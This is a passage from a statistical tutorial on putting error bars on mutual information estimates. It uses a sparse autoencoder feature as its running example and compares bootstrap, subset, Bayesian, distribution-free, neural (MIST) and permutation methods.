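All the formulas so far take N to be the number of independent observations. Suppose the 400 prompts are really 100 prompts, each in four slightly different wordings, and the wording never affects either the feature or the property. Using only one wording of each prompt would give the same table of shares, and so the same estimate. The researcher therefore has only 100 independent observations, and the standard error is 0.0115 nats instead of 0.0058. If the variables were independent, the average false dependence would be 0.005 nats instead of 0.00125, so an estimate of 0.0067 is much weaker evidence of dependence.

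Observations are usually related but not copies of each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision. The variance formula of Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou covers related observations in sequences with limited memory. It replaces Var(L) with Var(L) plus twice the sum of the covariances between one observation's log ratio and those of later observations. If nearby log ratios tend to be high or low together, the sum is positive and the standard error is larger.

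Maurice Bartlett proposed a correction for correlations between time series in 1935, which *Assessing Time Series Correlation Significance* (2024) describes and extends. It uses the autocorrelation of each series, meaning its correlation with itself k steps later. If these are a_k and b_k for two otherwise unrelated series, then for long series

effective N ≈ N / (1 + 2 Σ a_k b_k)

where the sum runs over all positive k. The formula carries over directly to a 2 by 2 table, because Pearson's χ² is N times the squared correlation between two variables coded as 0 and 1. Only the products of the autocorrelations matter, so if either series has none, the effective size is close to N. If one series tends to alternate while the other persists, the effective size can even exceed N.

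Suppose the researcher records the feature and the property at 400 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) of one long text, instead of on 400 separate prompts. Features and topics often persist for many tokens. If both autocorrelations are 0.9 at a lag of one token, 0.81 at two and so on, their products sum to about 4.3 and the effective sample size is only 42. The estimate for two unrelated variables would then average about 0.012 nats, almost twice the 0.0067 in the running example.

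A longer text does not solve the problem for tests of independence. *Assessing the Significance of Directed and Multivariate Measures of Linear Dependence* (2020) found that standard tests of mutual information between independent but autocorrelated series were invalid regardless of the length of the series. The effective sample size grows with N but remains the same fraction of it, so 2NÎ is always too large by the same factor, about 9.5 in the token example. Tests that used the effective sample size gave correct results. Shuffling individual observations to estimate the distribution under independence does not help, because it destroys the autocorrelation. *Detecting causal associations in large nonlinear time series datasets* (2017) notes that the true distribution is typically wider than the shuffled one, which leads to false positives.

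Approximately the same fraction applies to the precision of an estimate when the dependence is weak. With autocorrelations like those in the token example, measuring a mutual information of 0.001 nats to within 10% would take about 1.9 million tokens, compared with 200,000 independent observations.

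## How does the bootstrap turn one estimate into a distribution?

The researcher in the running example has one set of 400 prompts and one estimate. The standard-error formula applies to plug-in estimates, and most other estimators have no equivalent formula. The bootstrap, which the statistician Bradley Efron invented, uses computation instead. The researcher treats the sample as if it were the population, draws many new samples from it, and records how much the estimate varies across them.

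### The reasoning and the algorithm

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, presents the bootstrap as an extension of using a sample standard deviation in a formula when the true one is unknown. The bootstrap substitutes the whole observed distribution for the unknown true distribution. If the observed shares are close to the true probabilities, resampled estimates should scatter around the observed estimate much as estimates from real samples scatter around the true value.

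For the running example, the steps are:

1. Draw 400 prompts at random from the original 400, with replacement, keeping each prompt's feature value and property value together.
2. Count the four cells of the new table and compute the mutual information, written Î*.
3. Repeat many times, for example 10,000.
4. Summarise the values of Î*. Their standard deviation is the bootstrap standard error, their mean minus Î is an estimate of the bias, and their percentiles can serve as the ends of an interval.

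Any given prompt will be absent from about 37% of the resamples and will appear more than once in about 26%.

Keeping the pairs together in step 1 is essential. If the researcher drew feature values and property values separately, the resamples would come from a population in which the two are independent, and Î* would average about 0.00125 nats however strong the real dependence was. *Semiparametric estimation of mutual information and related criteria* (2015) deliberately uses separate draws to measure how large an estimate independence alone can produce. It is easy to draw separately by accident, because the *bootstrap* function in SciPy, a popular Python library, resamples each variable separately unless the user sets its "paired" option to true.

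The bootstrap draws its resamples from the original sample, so the estimates computed from them are centred near Î, not I. Hesterberg stresses that no number of resamples will improve the original estimate. We can use them only to judge how precise it is.

### The bootstrap distribution in the running example

For a 2 by 2 table, the bootstrap distribution can be approximated without a computer. Under independence, 2NÎ is roughly the square of a standard normal variable Z. The bootstrap population is the observed table, which has a mutual information of 0.0067 nats, so the normal variable no longer has a mean of zero. Its square then follows a noncentral chi-square distribution:

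2NÎ* ≈ (Z + √λ)², where λ = 2NÎ

The quantity λ is the noncentrality parameter. Here it is 800 × 0.0067, or 5.36, and its square root is 2.32.

The mean of this distribution is 1 + λ, or 6.36. Dividing by 800 gives an average Î* of 0.0080 nats, which is 0.00125 above the observed estimate. The variance is 2 + 4λ, which gives a standard error of 0.0061 nats, close to the 0.0060 from the formula for weak dependence.

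The upper end of the middle 95% is at Z = 1.96, where Î* is 4.28² / 800, or 0.023 nats. The lower end is about 0.0002 nats, because about 2.5% of draws put Z between −2.72 and −1.91, where it nearly cancels 2.32 and the square is at most 0.17. In about 1% of resamples, Z is below −2.32 and the dependence changes direction, so the feature fires less often when the property is present. Î* rises again as Z falls further.

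The distribution therefore has a long right tail. The median resampled estimate is 0.0067 nats, but estimates above the median are further from it on average than those below, which raises the mean to 0.0080 nats.

### Four kinds of interval

There are several ways to turn this distribution into a 95% confidence interval, and they give noticeably different answers here.

| Interval | Lower and upper ends | Running example (nats) |
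|---|---|---|
| Standard-error | Î ± 1.96 bootstrap standard errors | −0.005 to 0.019 |
| Percentile | 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of Î* | 0.0002 to 0.023 |
| Basic | 2Î minus the 97.5th percentile, and 2Î minus the 2.5th | −0.009 to 0.013 |
| Bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) | Adjusted percentiles of Î* | 0.0002 to 0.023 |

Unlike the standard-error interval, the percentile interval reflects the skew and never includes negative values. It also doesn't depend on the scale used, so bootstrapping the square root of Î and then squaring the endpoints gives the same interval. However, because resampled estimates cannot be negative, a lower endpoint above zero is not evidence of dependence.

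The basic interval has a more direct justification, which is the assumption that Î* − Î has the same distribution as Î − I. The resampled estimates can be as much as 0.016 nats above Î, so Î might be as much as 0.016 nats above I. The interval therefore extends further below Î than above it, the opposite of the percentile interval. Here most of the part below Î is also below zero, and mutual information cannot be negative.

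The right direction depends on what causes the asymmetry. If the estimator adds a constant bias, Hesterberg shows that the percentile interval contains the bias twice, once from the original sample and once from the resampling, while the basic interval removes it. A table with many cells is close to this case. If the asymmetry comes from the scale on which the researcher measures the quantity, the percentile interval is right. The 2 by 2 example is closer to this second case, since the square root of Î* is nearly normal.

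BCa tries to tell these cases apart using the bootstrap distribution itself. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, explain that it replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with those at

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and z is −1.96 or 1.96. The bias correction z₀ depends on the share of resampled estimates below Î, and is zero if that share is exactly half. The acceleration a measures how quickly the standard error changes as the true value changes, on a scale where the estimates are roughly normal. In one of their examples, with data from 20 patients, 59% of the resampled estimates were below the original and a was 0.105. The 90% interval then ran from the 15.7th to the 99.5th percentile, instead of from the 5th to the 95th.

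In the running example, about half of the bootstrap estimates fall below Î and the acceleration a is about −0.003, so BCa barely changes the interval. It leaves the average bias of 0.00125 nats uncorrected because z₀ measures median bias, which is absent here.

### How many resamples are enough

Efron advised in 1993 that 200 resamples, or even 25, were enough for a standard error and 1,000 for a confidence interval. DiCiccio and Efron recommended about 2,000 for BCa intervals. Hesterberg considers these figures too low now that computers are faster, because two people who analyse the same data should not reach different conclusions by chance. He calculates that keeping the error in each 2.5% tail within a tenth of its size takes about 5,000 resamples for a standard-error interval and about 15,000 for a percentile interval. The basic interval uses the same percentiles, so it needs the same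 number. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, and SciPy's default is 9,999.

In the running example, 200 resamples would give the standard error to within about 7%, which is enough for most purposes. The upper end of the percentile interval needs more because it depends on a few extreme resamples. It would typically vary between runs by about 0.0009 nats with 1,000 resamples and about 0.0003 with 10,000. The bias estimate also needs more than 200, because with 200 its random error would be about 0.0004 nats, a third of the bias.

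### Subtracting the bias

The bootstrap can also correct the estimate. In *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues, 2013), the corrected value is

Î_corrected = Î − (mean of Î* − Î) = 2Î − mean of Î*

In the running example this is 0.0134 − 0.0080, or about 0.0055 nats when only the final result is rounded, which matches the Miller-Madow correction. Like that correction, it can give a negative value, because resamples of a table that shows no dependence will usually show some dependence.

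Hesterberg generally advises against such corrections because bias estimates can be very noisy. A common rule of thumb is to ignore a bias smaller than a quarter of the standard error. The bias in the running example is about a fifth of the standard error, so it needs no correction by that rule. The case for correcting is stronger in larger tables, where the bias can exceed the standard error.

DeDeo and colleagues tested the correction on randomly generated tables against NSB, a Bayesian estimator. For 4 by 4 tables with 16 observations, the typical error was 0.28 bits for the bootstrap and 0.19 for NSB. With 256 observations, both had an error of about 0.05 bits. DeDeo and colleagues recommend the bootstrap only when there are at least as many observations as cells.

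Even at that limit, much of the bias can remain, because a cell that is empty in the data is empty in every resample. In the earlier 20 by 20 example, the bootstrap would account for only about 0.31 of the 0.53 nats of false dependence, leaving roughly 0.22, slightly less than Miller-Madow leaves.

The paper also applies the method to military records from Afghanistan. For each day of 2007, the authors graded insurgent violence in two neighbouring provinces on a four-level scale, and they estimated the mutual information between the provinces as 0.04 ± 0.02 bits after correction. With 365 days and 16 possible combinations, the expected false dependence is about 0.018 bits, so an uncorrected estimate would have been about 0.06 bits. The error bar is probably too small because the resampling treats days as independent, while violence is likely to persist from day to day and follow the seasons,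 as the authors suggest. Their simulated tables also had an average mutual information of 0.55 bits, so they are a poor test of error bars for dependence this weak.

### GMM-MI

The mixture method of Piras and colleagues, which they call GMM-MI, has a bootstrap built in. They designed it for interpreting deep networks, where they wanted to know whether a trend in mutual information was larger than its uncertainty. It has seven steps:

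1. Start with one Gaussian component and set up several mixtures with random initial values, because a single start may lead to a poor fit.
2. Divide the data into parts. Fit each mixture to all but one part and measure how well it predicts the part left out, repeating this for each part.
3. Keep the mixture with the best average score on the held-out data, and store the parameters of its best single fit.
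4. Add a component and repeat steps 1 to 3 until the score stops improving by more than a chosen threshold.
5. Draw bootstrap samples, 100 in the paper's experiments, and fit a mixture with the chosen number of components to each, starting from the stored parameters.
6. For each fitted mixture, draw a large number of random points and average the log ratio of the joint density to the product of the separate densities. This is Monte Carlo integration.
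7. Report the mean and standard deviation of the resulting values.

Starting each fit from stored parameters makes the bootstrap fast. On the paper's Gaussian test data, with 200 points, the whole procedure took about a second. The fitted densities are smooth, so the duplicate points in a bootstrap sample do little harm, whereas they badly distort the nearest-neighbour estimator's results.

Step 7 is harder to defend for small estimates. The mean of the bootstrap values contains the bias twice, which is why Hesterberg warns against using it in place of the original estimate. For 400 independent Gaussian pairs and a single component, the original estimate would average 0.00125 nats and the bootstrap mean would average 0.0025. This hardly matters at the correlation of 0.6 that Piras and colleagues used to test for bias, where the true value is 0.223 nats. A mean and standard deviation also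 don't show the skew that weak dependence produces, so reporting percentiles as well would be better.

The Monte Carlo integration also adds noise. With M random points, it adds a variance of Var(L)/M to the variance of about Var(L)/N from the sample, where L is again the log ratio for one observation. With 200 observations and 10,000 random points, the addition is negligible. If N and M were equal, the reported standard deviation would be about 40% too large, so larger data sets need a larger M.

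### Resampling whole prompts or documents

The bootstrap assumes that the researcher resamples the data in the same way they were generated. In the earlier example of 100 prompts with four wordings each, the researcher should draw 100 prompts with replacement and keep all four wordings of each. The bootstrap standard error is then about 0.014 nats instead of 0.006, and the upper end of the percentile interval rises from 0.023 to 0.049. Resampling the 400 rows separately would hide this extra uncertainty, because it would treat the four wordings of a prompt as independent evidence.

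Likewise, a researcher with activations from many documents should resample whole documents and include every token from each one drawn. The precision then depends far more on the number of documents than on the number of tokens. This method can't be used with only one document.

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, use the bootstrap in a study of Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They analyze 196,175 residues, the amino acids that make up protein chains. One sparse autoencoder feature fires on a particular histidine, a type of amino acid, in a motif found in enzymes called kinases. Among histidines, this motif is 114 times as common where the feature fires as it is overall. They resampled whole proteins 2,000 times, because residues in the same protein are not independent, and obtained a 95% interval of 68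 to 178 for this ratio of frequencies. The resampling would be the same for mutual information.

The right unit to resample depends on the claim. Jedryszek and Crook also asked whether features that reappear when the autoencoder is retrained are more likely to match known biological concepts. Across 21 layers of the model, selecting such features increased the share that matched by a factor of 1.97. They resampled whole layers to obtain an interval of 1.72 to 2.24 for this factor. Resampling layers allows for similarities among features in the same layer, but it treats the layers as independent, which is doubtful because each layer builds on the output of earlier ones.

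### Uncertainty that the bootstrap leaves out

A bootstrap interval reflects only the variation that the resampling reproduces. In the running example, the language model and the sparse autoencoder stay fixed, so the interval describes one feature of one trained autoencoder. A second autoencoder, trained on the same activations from a different random start, may not contain that feature.

Jedryszek and Crook compared three autoencoders trained in this way. For each known concept and layer, they took the feature in the first autoencoder that best matched the concept and looked for a counterpart in the other two. They found counterparts in both for 56% of the features that matched a type of amino acid, but for only 15% of those that matched a biological function. The histidine feature was among the less stable. We therefore can't tell from the interval of 68 to 178 whether a retrained autoencoder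 would have a similar feature.

Retraining the estimator is a separate source of variation. When Piras and colleagues bootstrapped the neural estimator of Belghazi and colleagues, they trained a new network on each resample, so the error bar included the effect of random initial weights and was wider than GMM-MI's. A researcher who trains the network once and resamples only its outputs will miss this variation. GMM-MI chooses the number of components once and keeps it fixed, so its error bar leaves out uncertainty in that choice, although Piras and colleagues found that other ways of choosing the number gave estimates that agreed within the error bars.

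The bootstrap also cannot show how the estimate would change with a different mix of prompts. Half of the prompts in the running example have the property. Suppose that only 5% of prompts in ordinary use do, while the feature still fires on 30% of prompts with the property and 20% of those without it. The true mutual information would then be 0.0013 nats, about a fifth of the estimate. With 40,000 prompts in the original proportions, the percentile interval would run from about 0.0056 to 0.0079 nats, which excludes this value.

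## When does the bootstrap give a wrong interval, and what can replace it?

The bootstrap gives a sensible interval in the running example because the plug-in estimate barely changes when a resample contains a prompt twice and its bias is small compared with its spread. With other estimators or larger tables, the interval can exclude the true value almost every time. The bootstrap also fails whenever the variables are independent, and independence is usually what a researcher most wants to rule out.

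### Duplicated points

An observation in a bootstrap resample has one other copy there on average, and about 63% have at least one. These copies are harmless in a table of counts, because each just adds one to a cell. For the nearest-neighbour (KSG) estimator, however, a copy is a neighbour at distance zero. The KSG estimate rises when a point's neighbours are closer than independence predicts, so the copies raise it as a very strong dependence on a tiny scale would.

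Holmes and Nemenman measured this effect on Gaussian pairs with ρ = 0.6, for which the true value is 0.32 bits. Their 20 fresh samples of 200 points had given 0.32 ± 0.12 bits. When they bootstrapped a single sample of 200 points, they got 1.32 ± 0.21 bits, with a mean about four times the true value and a standard deviation nearly twice that of the fresh samples. They concluded that nobody should use the bootstrap, at least in its simple form, to estimate mutual information or its error bars.

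Their more general reason, that the bootstrap works only for quantities that are linear in the probabilities, such as an average, is too strong. Mutual information is not linear in the probabilities, yet the bootstrap standard error in the running example, 0.0061 nats, agrees well with the 0.0060 from the formula. The bootstrap needs an estimate that responds smoothly to small changes in the observed frequencies.

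Piras and colleagues replied by repeating the test, bootstrapping one sample of 200 points 20 times. With KSG, the mean was again about four times too high, even though they used three neighbours instead of one. Copies of a point still take up some of its three nearest-neighbour places, so increasing k slightly doesn't fix the problem. Their own method, GMM-MI, gave a mean close to the true value, as did the neural estimator of Belghazi and colleagues. A smooth density fitted to 200 points changes little if some of the points are counted twice.

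The problem therefore comes from combining the bootstrap with a nearest-neighbour estimator, and a researcher who wants bootstrap error bars should choose a smoother estimator. However, the test used only one data set, with fairly strong dependence. It rules out a fourfold error, but it doesn't show whether a 95% interval from GMM-MI would contain the true value 95% of the time.

Grigorenko and Grigorenko, by contrast, recommend bootstrapping KSG to improve its estimates. Their evidence is that 1,000 simulated estimates averaged close to the true value, but each estimate came from a fresh sample, without the duplicates that bootstrapping creates. They did bootstrap one real data set, the daily returns of Coca-Cola and McDonald's shares. The average over 50 resamples was slightly above 0.124, the value they calculated from the correlation of 0.3975 using the Gaussian formula, and they attribute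 the excess to non-normal returns. But 0.124 is in bits, while the paper's simulations are in nats, in which the Gaussian value would be 0.086. If the bootstrap estimate is also in nats, the excess is much larger than it looks, and duplicated days may explain part of it.

Other statistics built from neighbouring points have the same problem. Lin and Han (2023), in *On the failure of the bootstrap for Chatterjee's rank correlation*, studied a measure of dependence that is 0 for independent variables and 1 if Y is a function of X. To compute it, one sorts the pairs by x and adds up the changes in the rank of y from each pair to the next. A small total indicates strong dependence. In a resample, about 37% of the pairs are followed by a copy of themselves, so the rank does not change. The resampled correlation of independent variables therefore averages about 0.37 instead of 0.

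Lin and Han proved that the bootstrap gives the wrong variance for independent variables, and used simulations to study dependent ones. With 1,000 to 10,000 Gaussian pairs, 95% intervals that ignored the upward shift in the resampled estimates never contained the true value. Measuring the spread around the mean of those estimates corrected for the shift, but with 10,000 pairs the coverage (the share of intervals containing the true value) was 92% for independent variables and 77% at ρ = 0.9. Intervals based on a variance formula they had derived earlier had 94% to 95% coverage.

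### Bias that resampling repeats

Resampled estimates are biased upward twice, once by the original sampling and once by the resampling. The two biases are nearly equal if every cell of the observed table is occupied, because the bias of the plug-in estimate depends mainly on the number of possible cells.

For the 2 by 2 table, the bias is only 0.00125 nats, so it hardly matters that resampling adds it a second time. But suppose the researcher sorts the feature's activation into 20 levels, and the activation is independent of the property. The bias is then 0.024 nats, so a typical estimate is 0.024 and the resampled estimates average about 0.048. The 95% percentile interval runs from roughly 0.025 to 0.077 nats, which excludes both the true value of zero and the original estimate.

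The basic interval removes both copies of the bias. In this example it runs from about −0.029 to 0.023 nats and includes zero. Subtracting the bootstrap estimate of the bias from Î also works here.

### Independent variables

If the variables are independent, the bootstrap distribution has the wrong shape as well as the wrong centre, and a larger sample does not help. For a 2 by 2 table, 2NÎ behaves like Z², the square of a standard normal variable. The same quantity computed from a bootstrap resample behaves like (Z + √λ)², where λ is the value of 2NÎ in the original sample. Because Î shrinks in proportion to 1/N, λ averages 1 however large the sample, and it would have to approach zero for the two distributions to match.

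The true variance of 2NÎ is 2, while the bootstrap variance is 2 + 4λ, which averages 6. The bootstrap variance is therefore three times the true variance on average, whether there are 400 prompts or 400,000. The same factor applies to larger tables if their cells are well filled.

A worse problem with the percentile interval is that its lower end is nearly always above zero, because resampled estimates are almost never exactly zero. With 400 prompts and λ = 1, the lower end would be about 0.000003 nats. Independent variables have a true mutual information of zero, so for them a nominal 95% interval has practically 0% coverage.

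Statisticians have known about related failures for decades. Lin and Han list several measures of dependence, including Hoeffding's 1948 measure, for which the bootstrap fails at independence. The statistic becomes degenerate there, meaning that the leading, approximately normal part of its error vanishes and leaves a remainder that is not normal. The same thing happens to mutual information, because the log ratio L is zero for every observation when the variables are independent. Lin and Han also list failures for quantities at the edge of their possible range, as mutual information is when it equals zero. The bootstrap does work for the rank correlations of Spearman and Kendall, which can be positive or negative. Its failure for Chatterjee's correlation has a different cause, because that statistic is approximately normal at independence.

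This suggests that for a 2 by 2 table, the researcher can fix the problem by bootstrapping a quantity with a sign. The researcher can code the feature and the property as 0 or 1, bootstrap their correlation, and convert the interval to mutual information in the same way as for Gaussian data. If the variables are independent, the correlation interval would include zero in about 95% of samples, and the converted interval would then start at zero. Dependence in a larger table has no single sign, so the researcher needs a separate test of independence, such as a permutation test.

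### Bias larger than the spread

The basic interval worked with 20 activation levels because each cell held about ten prompts, enough for the resamples to reproduce the bias. This is no longer true in the earlier example of two independent variables with 20 bins each and 400 observations. The estimate there is about 0.53 nats, all of it false, and the bootstrap accounts for only 0.31 of this. The approximate 95% intervals are:

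| Interval | Lower and upper ends (nats) |
|---|---|
| Standard-error | 0.46 to 0.59 |
| Percentile | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Basic | 0.15 to 0.28 |
| Bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) | Undefined |

None of these intervals contains zero. BCa cannot produce an interval here because its correction depends on the share of resampled estimates that fall below the original estimate, and that share is practically zero.

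Paninski warned about this in 2003, writing that standard confidence intervals "drastically underestimate the error" of the common estimators. He gives a rule of thumb for the balance between variance and bias. With m cells,

variance / bias² ≈ N (ln m)² / m²

If the ratio is well above 1, most of the error is random and an interval based on the spread may be roughly right, but below 1 the bias dominates. The ratio is about 48 for the running example, which has four cells, and about 0.09 for the 20 by 20 table, which would need roughly 4,500 observations to bring it up to 1. The rule uses the largest possible variance for any distribution, so the true ratio is often lower. In the 20 by 20 example, the bias is about 18 times the standard deviation.

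Continuous data can have the same problem, as in the simulations where KSG intervals for cubed variables narrowed around a wrong value. When Grigorenko and Grigorenko cubed real Coca-Cola returns, the estimate similarly settled below zero, although true mutual information cannot be negative. Resampling cannot reveal this error because every resample has the same awkward distribution as the original. The researcher has to reduce the bias before calculating an interval, for example by using fewer bins or by converting the data to ranks and then to normal values.

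### Variance from non-overlapping subsets

Holmes and Nemenman propose a way to get error bars for KSG without creating duplicates. It relies on the variance shrinking in proportion to 1/N:

1. Split the N observations at random into n equal subsets with no overlap, and compute the estimate on each.
2. Calculate the variance of these n estimates. This is the variance for a sample of size N/n.
3. Repeat with several values of n, for example 2 to 10.
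4. Divide each variance by n to scale it to the full sample, and average the results, giving each a weight of n − 1.

They tested this on 1,000 Gaussian pairs with ρ = 0.6. The result almost exactly matched the variance across 100,000 independent samples of that size.

Holmes and Nemenman's formula for the uncertainty of the result implies that the standard error should be accurate to about 10% with n from 2 to 10. This assumes that the nine splits are independent, although they all use the same data. Holmes and Nemenman advise against averaging over many random splits with the same n because such splits are not independent, and this problem probably applies in part to splits with different n. A single split into ten subsets would give the standard error to within about 24%, so the real accuracy is probably between 10% and 24%.

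The method also works for other estimators, but the 1/N rule fails for plug-in estimates near independence, where part of the variance shrinks as 1/N². In the running example, splitting the data into 2 to 10 subsets would give a standard error of about 0.0075 nats instead of 0.0060. If the variables were independent, the standard error would be about 2.7 times too large. Both errors overstate the uncertainty, which is safer than understating it. Related observations, such as different wordings of one prompt, should stay in the same subset.

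### Checking whether the estimate drifts

The same subsets can reveal bias. If the average estimate changes steadily with subset size, the estimator must be biased at some of those sizes. Holmes and Nemenman split 400 Gaussian pairs into subsets of various sizes, down to 40 points. With k = 20, the estimates were clearly too low in the smaller subsets. With k = 1, the average changed little with subset size, but the estimates were very noisy and some were negative. With k = 4, the average stayed close to the true value and the noise was moderate.

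They recommend using the k with the smallest variance among those for which any drift is small compared with the error bars. Nearby values of k should give similar estimates. They also applied the check to measurements of two proteins in 335 mouse cells, after transforming each variable to have a normal distribution. Again, k = 20 was biased downward, k = 1 was needlessly noisy and k = 4 was a good compromise.

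In the running example, the plug-in estimate would change noticeably with sample size. It would average about 0.018 nats over ten subsets of 40 prompts, with a random error of about 0.005, compared with 0.0067 nats for all 400 prompts. Because the bias of the plug-in estimate is proportional to 1/N, the researcher can extrapolate the trend to an infinite sample. On average this gives about 0.0055 nats, the same as the Miller-Madow corrected estimate.

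Grigorenko and Grigorenko suggest extrapolating KSG estimates by plotting them against 1/N and extending the line. Holmes and Nemenman advise against this because nobody knows how the bias of KSG depends on N. Their caution seems right. In Grigorenko and Grigorenko's paper, the estimates for cubed data appeared to converge to a wrong value, and extending that trend would lead to the same value.

For the same reason, a stable estimate is not necessarily correct. Holmes and Nemenman treat an estimate as unbiased only if it is stable over about a tenfold range of sample sizes, and they point out that for some data no estimator will work. Estimates slightly below zero are normal when the true value is close to zero, but if they are consistently negative by more than the error bars, the estimator has failed.

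### Bayesian posteriors for tables of counts

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution over the cell probabilities and updates it with the observed counts. The result, called the posterior, also gives a distribution for the mutual information. Zaffalon and Hutter (2002), in *Robust Feature Selection by Mutual Information Distributions*, use a Dirichlet prior, which has the same effect as adding extra counts to each cell. The uniform prior, for example, adds one. If c is the count in a cell including the extra ones, r and s are the totals of its row and column, and n is the overall total, the posterior mean is exactly

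E[I] = (1/n) Σ c [ ψ(c + 1) − ψ(r + 1) − ψ(s + 1) + ψ(n + 1) ]

where ψ is the digamma function, as in the KSG formula. They also derive an approximate variance, so the method needs no resampling.

With the uniform prior, the running example has a posterior mean of 0.0078 nats and a posterior standard deviation of 0.0059. The middle 95% of the posterior runs from about 0.0002 to 0.022 nats, almost the same as the percentile interval. Like the bootstrap mean, the posterior mean is above the plug-in estimate of 0.0067 because random variation around the observed shares adds some dependence on average. The posterior mean therefore does not correct the upward bias.

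The posterior also gives exact independence a probability of zero, whatever the data. Zaffalon and Hutter therefore ask whether the mutual information exceeds a small threshold, 0.003 nats. In the running example, the probability that it does is about 77%. They tested two rules for choosing a classifier's features. The strict rule keeps a feature only if its mutual information has at least a 95% probability of exceeding the threshold. The lenient rule discards a feature only if that probability is 5% or less. The strict rule would discard the feature in the running example, and the lenient rule would keep it.

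On ten data sets, the strict rule led to predictions at least as accurate as those from simply comparing the plug-in estimate with the threshold, usually with fewer variables. In a collection of emails, it kept an average of 123 out of 21,611 words as signs of spam, while the simple comparison kept 822. This is good evidence that accounting for uncertainty helps to select variables, but only indirect evidence about the intervals, because the experiments measured predictive accuracy, not coverage.

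With many cells, the choice of prior can largely determine the answer. Paninski shows that as the number of cells grows, a uniform prior concentrates the entropy around a single value before any data are observed. For a 20 by 20 table, the formula above gives a prior mean of 0.37 nats of mutual information. After 400 observations of two independent variables, the posterior mean would still be about 0.31 nats, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. The posterior interval would exclude the true value, zero, as clearly as the bootstrap intervals do.

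### Intervals that assume nothing about the distribution

For variables with a finite number of values, Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, derive intervals that are valid for every distribution and every sample size. They first bound the distance between the observed shares and the true probabilities, measured as the sum of the absolute differences over all m cells. With a probability of at least 1 − α, this distance is no more than

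ε = √( (2/N) ln[ (2^m − 2) / α ] )

They then calculate how much each of the three entropies in the mutual information could change if the shares moved by that distance. Adding the three changes gives the half-width of the interval.

In the running example, with α = 0.05, ε is about 0.17 and the interval is the estimate ± 0.96 nats. Mutual information between two binary variables cannot exceed 0.693 nats, so this interval includes every possible value. Reducing the half-width to 0.1 nats would take about 113,000 prompts, and reducing it to 0.01 would take about 22 million. The normal approximation gives a half-width of 0.01 with about 500 prompts, but without any guarantee.

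The intervals are so wide because the method assumes the worst case for each entropy separately, whereas the errors in the three entropies largely cancel. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that the intervals are not particularly tight, but their advantage is that the guarantee covers bias as well as random error. The intervals can also provide a valid lower limit for continuous variables, since binning cannot increase the true mutual information.

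### A network trained to predict the interval

In *MIST*, Gritsai, Richards and colleagues (2025) train a neural network that takes a whole data set as input and outputs an estimate of mutual information. They trained it on 625,000 synthetic data sets with known mutual information, each with 10 to 500 samples and 2 to 32 dimensions. Its average squared error was about a tenth of KSG's on new data sets from the families of distributions used in training, and about a fifth of KSG's on data sets from other families.

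A second version of the network predicts quantiles, which give an interval. In training for the 90% quantile, a prediction that is too low is penalized nine times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is smallest when the true value falls below the prediction 90% of the time. The result is closer to a Bayesian posterior than to the sampling distribution that Gritsai and colleagues say it approximates, because the network learns which true values tend to go with data like those it receives, and the training collection acts as the prior.

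Intervals from MIST contained the true value in about 80% of the test data sets, roughly twice the share for bootstrapped KSG. Both were nominally 95% intervals, so MIST's coverage is still well below the target. Bootstrapped KSG is also a weak baseline, because duplicated points distort the resamples and KSG underestimates mutual information in high dimensions. Comparing MIST with a bootstrap of a smoother estimator would have been a harder test.

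The errors are clearer at the most extreme quantiles. An interval from the 0% to the 100% quantile should always contain the true value. For familiar families of distributions, the true value was below this interval in 9.6% of data sets and above it in 4.3%. For unfamiliar families, the figures were 15.8% and 27.5%, so even the widest interval missed the true value 43% of the time. Gritsai and colleagues attribute much of this to the unfamiliar data sets typically having more mutual information, with a median of 2.4 compared with 1.4 in training. The network's intervals were often too low for these data sets.

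They propose detecting unfamiliar data by measuring how far the network's internal representation of a data set is from those of the training sets. This distance had a rank correlation of nearly 0.7 with the squared error but only about −0.3 with coverage, so it is a better guide to the estimate's accuracy than to the interval's reliability.

The running example has a suitable sample size and number of dimensions for MIST, but it is a poor candidate in other ways. The network was trained on continuous data, and Gritsai and colleagues say it might have difficulty with discrete distributions. Three quarters of the training sets also had a mutual information above 0.6, about 90 times the example's estimate of 0.0067 nats. In the tests, MIST occasionally placed a higher quantile below a lower one, but only when the true mutual information was less than 0.05.

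## How can a small estimate be told apart from zero?

A bootstrap interval for mutual information starts above zero whether or not the variables are dependent, so it cannot show whether the 0.0067 nats in the running example reflects a real dependence. The bootstrap shows how much the estimate might change with another 400 prompts. To judge whether the dependence is real, the researcher needs to know what estimates to expect if the feature and the property were unrelated.

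A permutation test shows what estimates to expect when the true mutual information is zero. It repeatedly shuffles one of the variables, so that each feature value is paired with the property value of a random prompt, and recomputes the estimate each time. Statisticians call the distribution of these shuffled estimates the permutation null. In the running example, the shuffled estimates average 0.00125 nats, compared with 0.0080 nats for the bootstrap estimates.

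### The permutation test

The test has four steps:

1. Compute Î from the original pairs.
2. Shuffle the property values among the 400 prompts, leave the feature values in place, and recompute the estimate.
3. Repeat step 2 B times, for example 9,999 times, and count the number b of shuffles whose estimate matches or exceeds Î.
4. Calculate the p-value, p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as large as Î if the variables are independent. Researchers usually reject independence when the p-value is 0.05 or less, which means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when the variables are independent.

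In the running example, about 280 of the 9,999 shuffles would match or exceed 0.0067 nats, so the p-value is 0.028. A shuffle destroys any dependence but preserves how often each value occurs, as *Topological Information Data Analysis* (2019) notes. The feature still fires on 100 prompts and 200 prompts still have the property, so only the overlap changes. For a 2 by 2 table, Fisher's exact test uses an exact formula for the distribution of the overlap over all possible shuffles.

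The added ones in the formula count the original data as one of the shuffles, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) shows. If the variables are independent, the original pairing is another random arrangement, so Î is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 estimates. The chance that at most b shuffles give an estimate at least as large as Î is therefore (b + 1) / (B + 1). The paper also gives the conditions under which this probability is exact.

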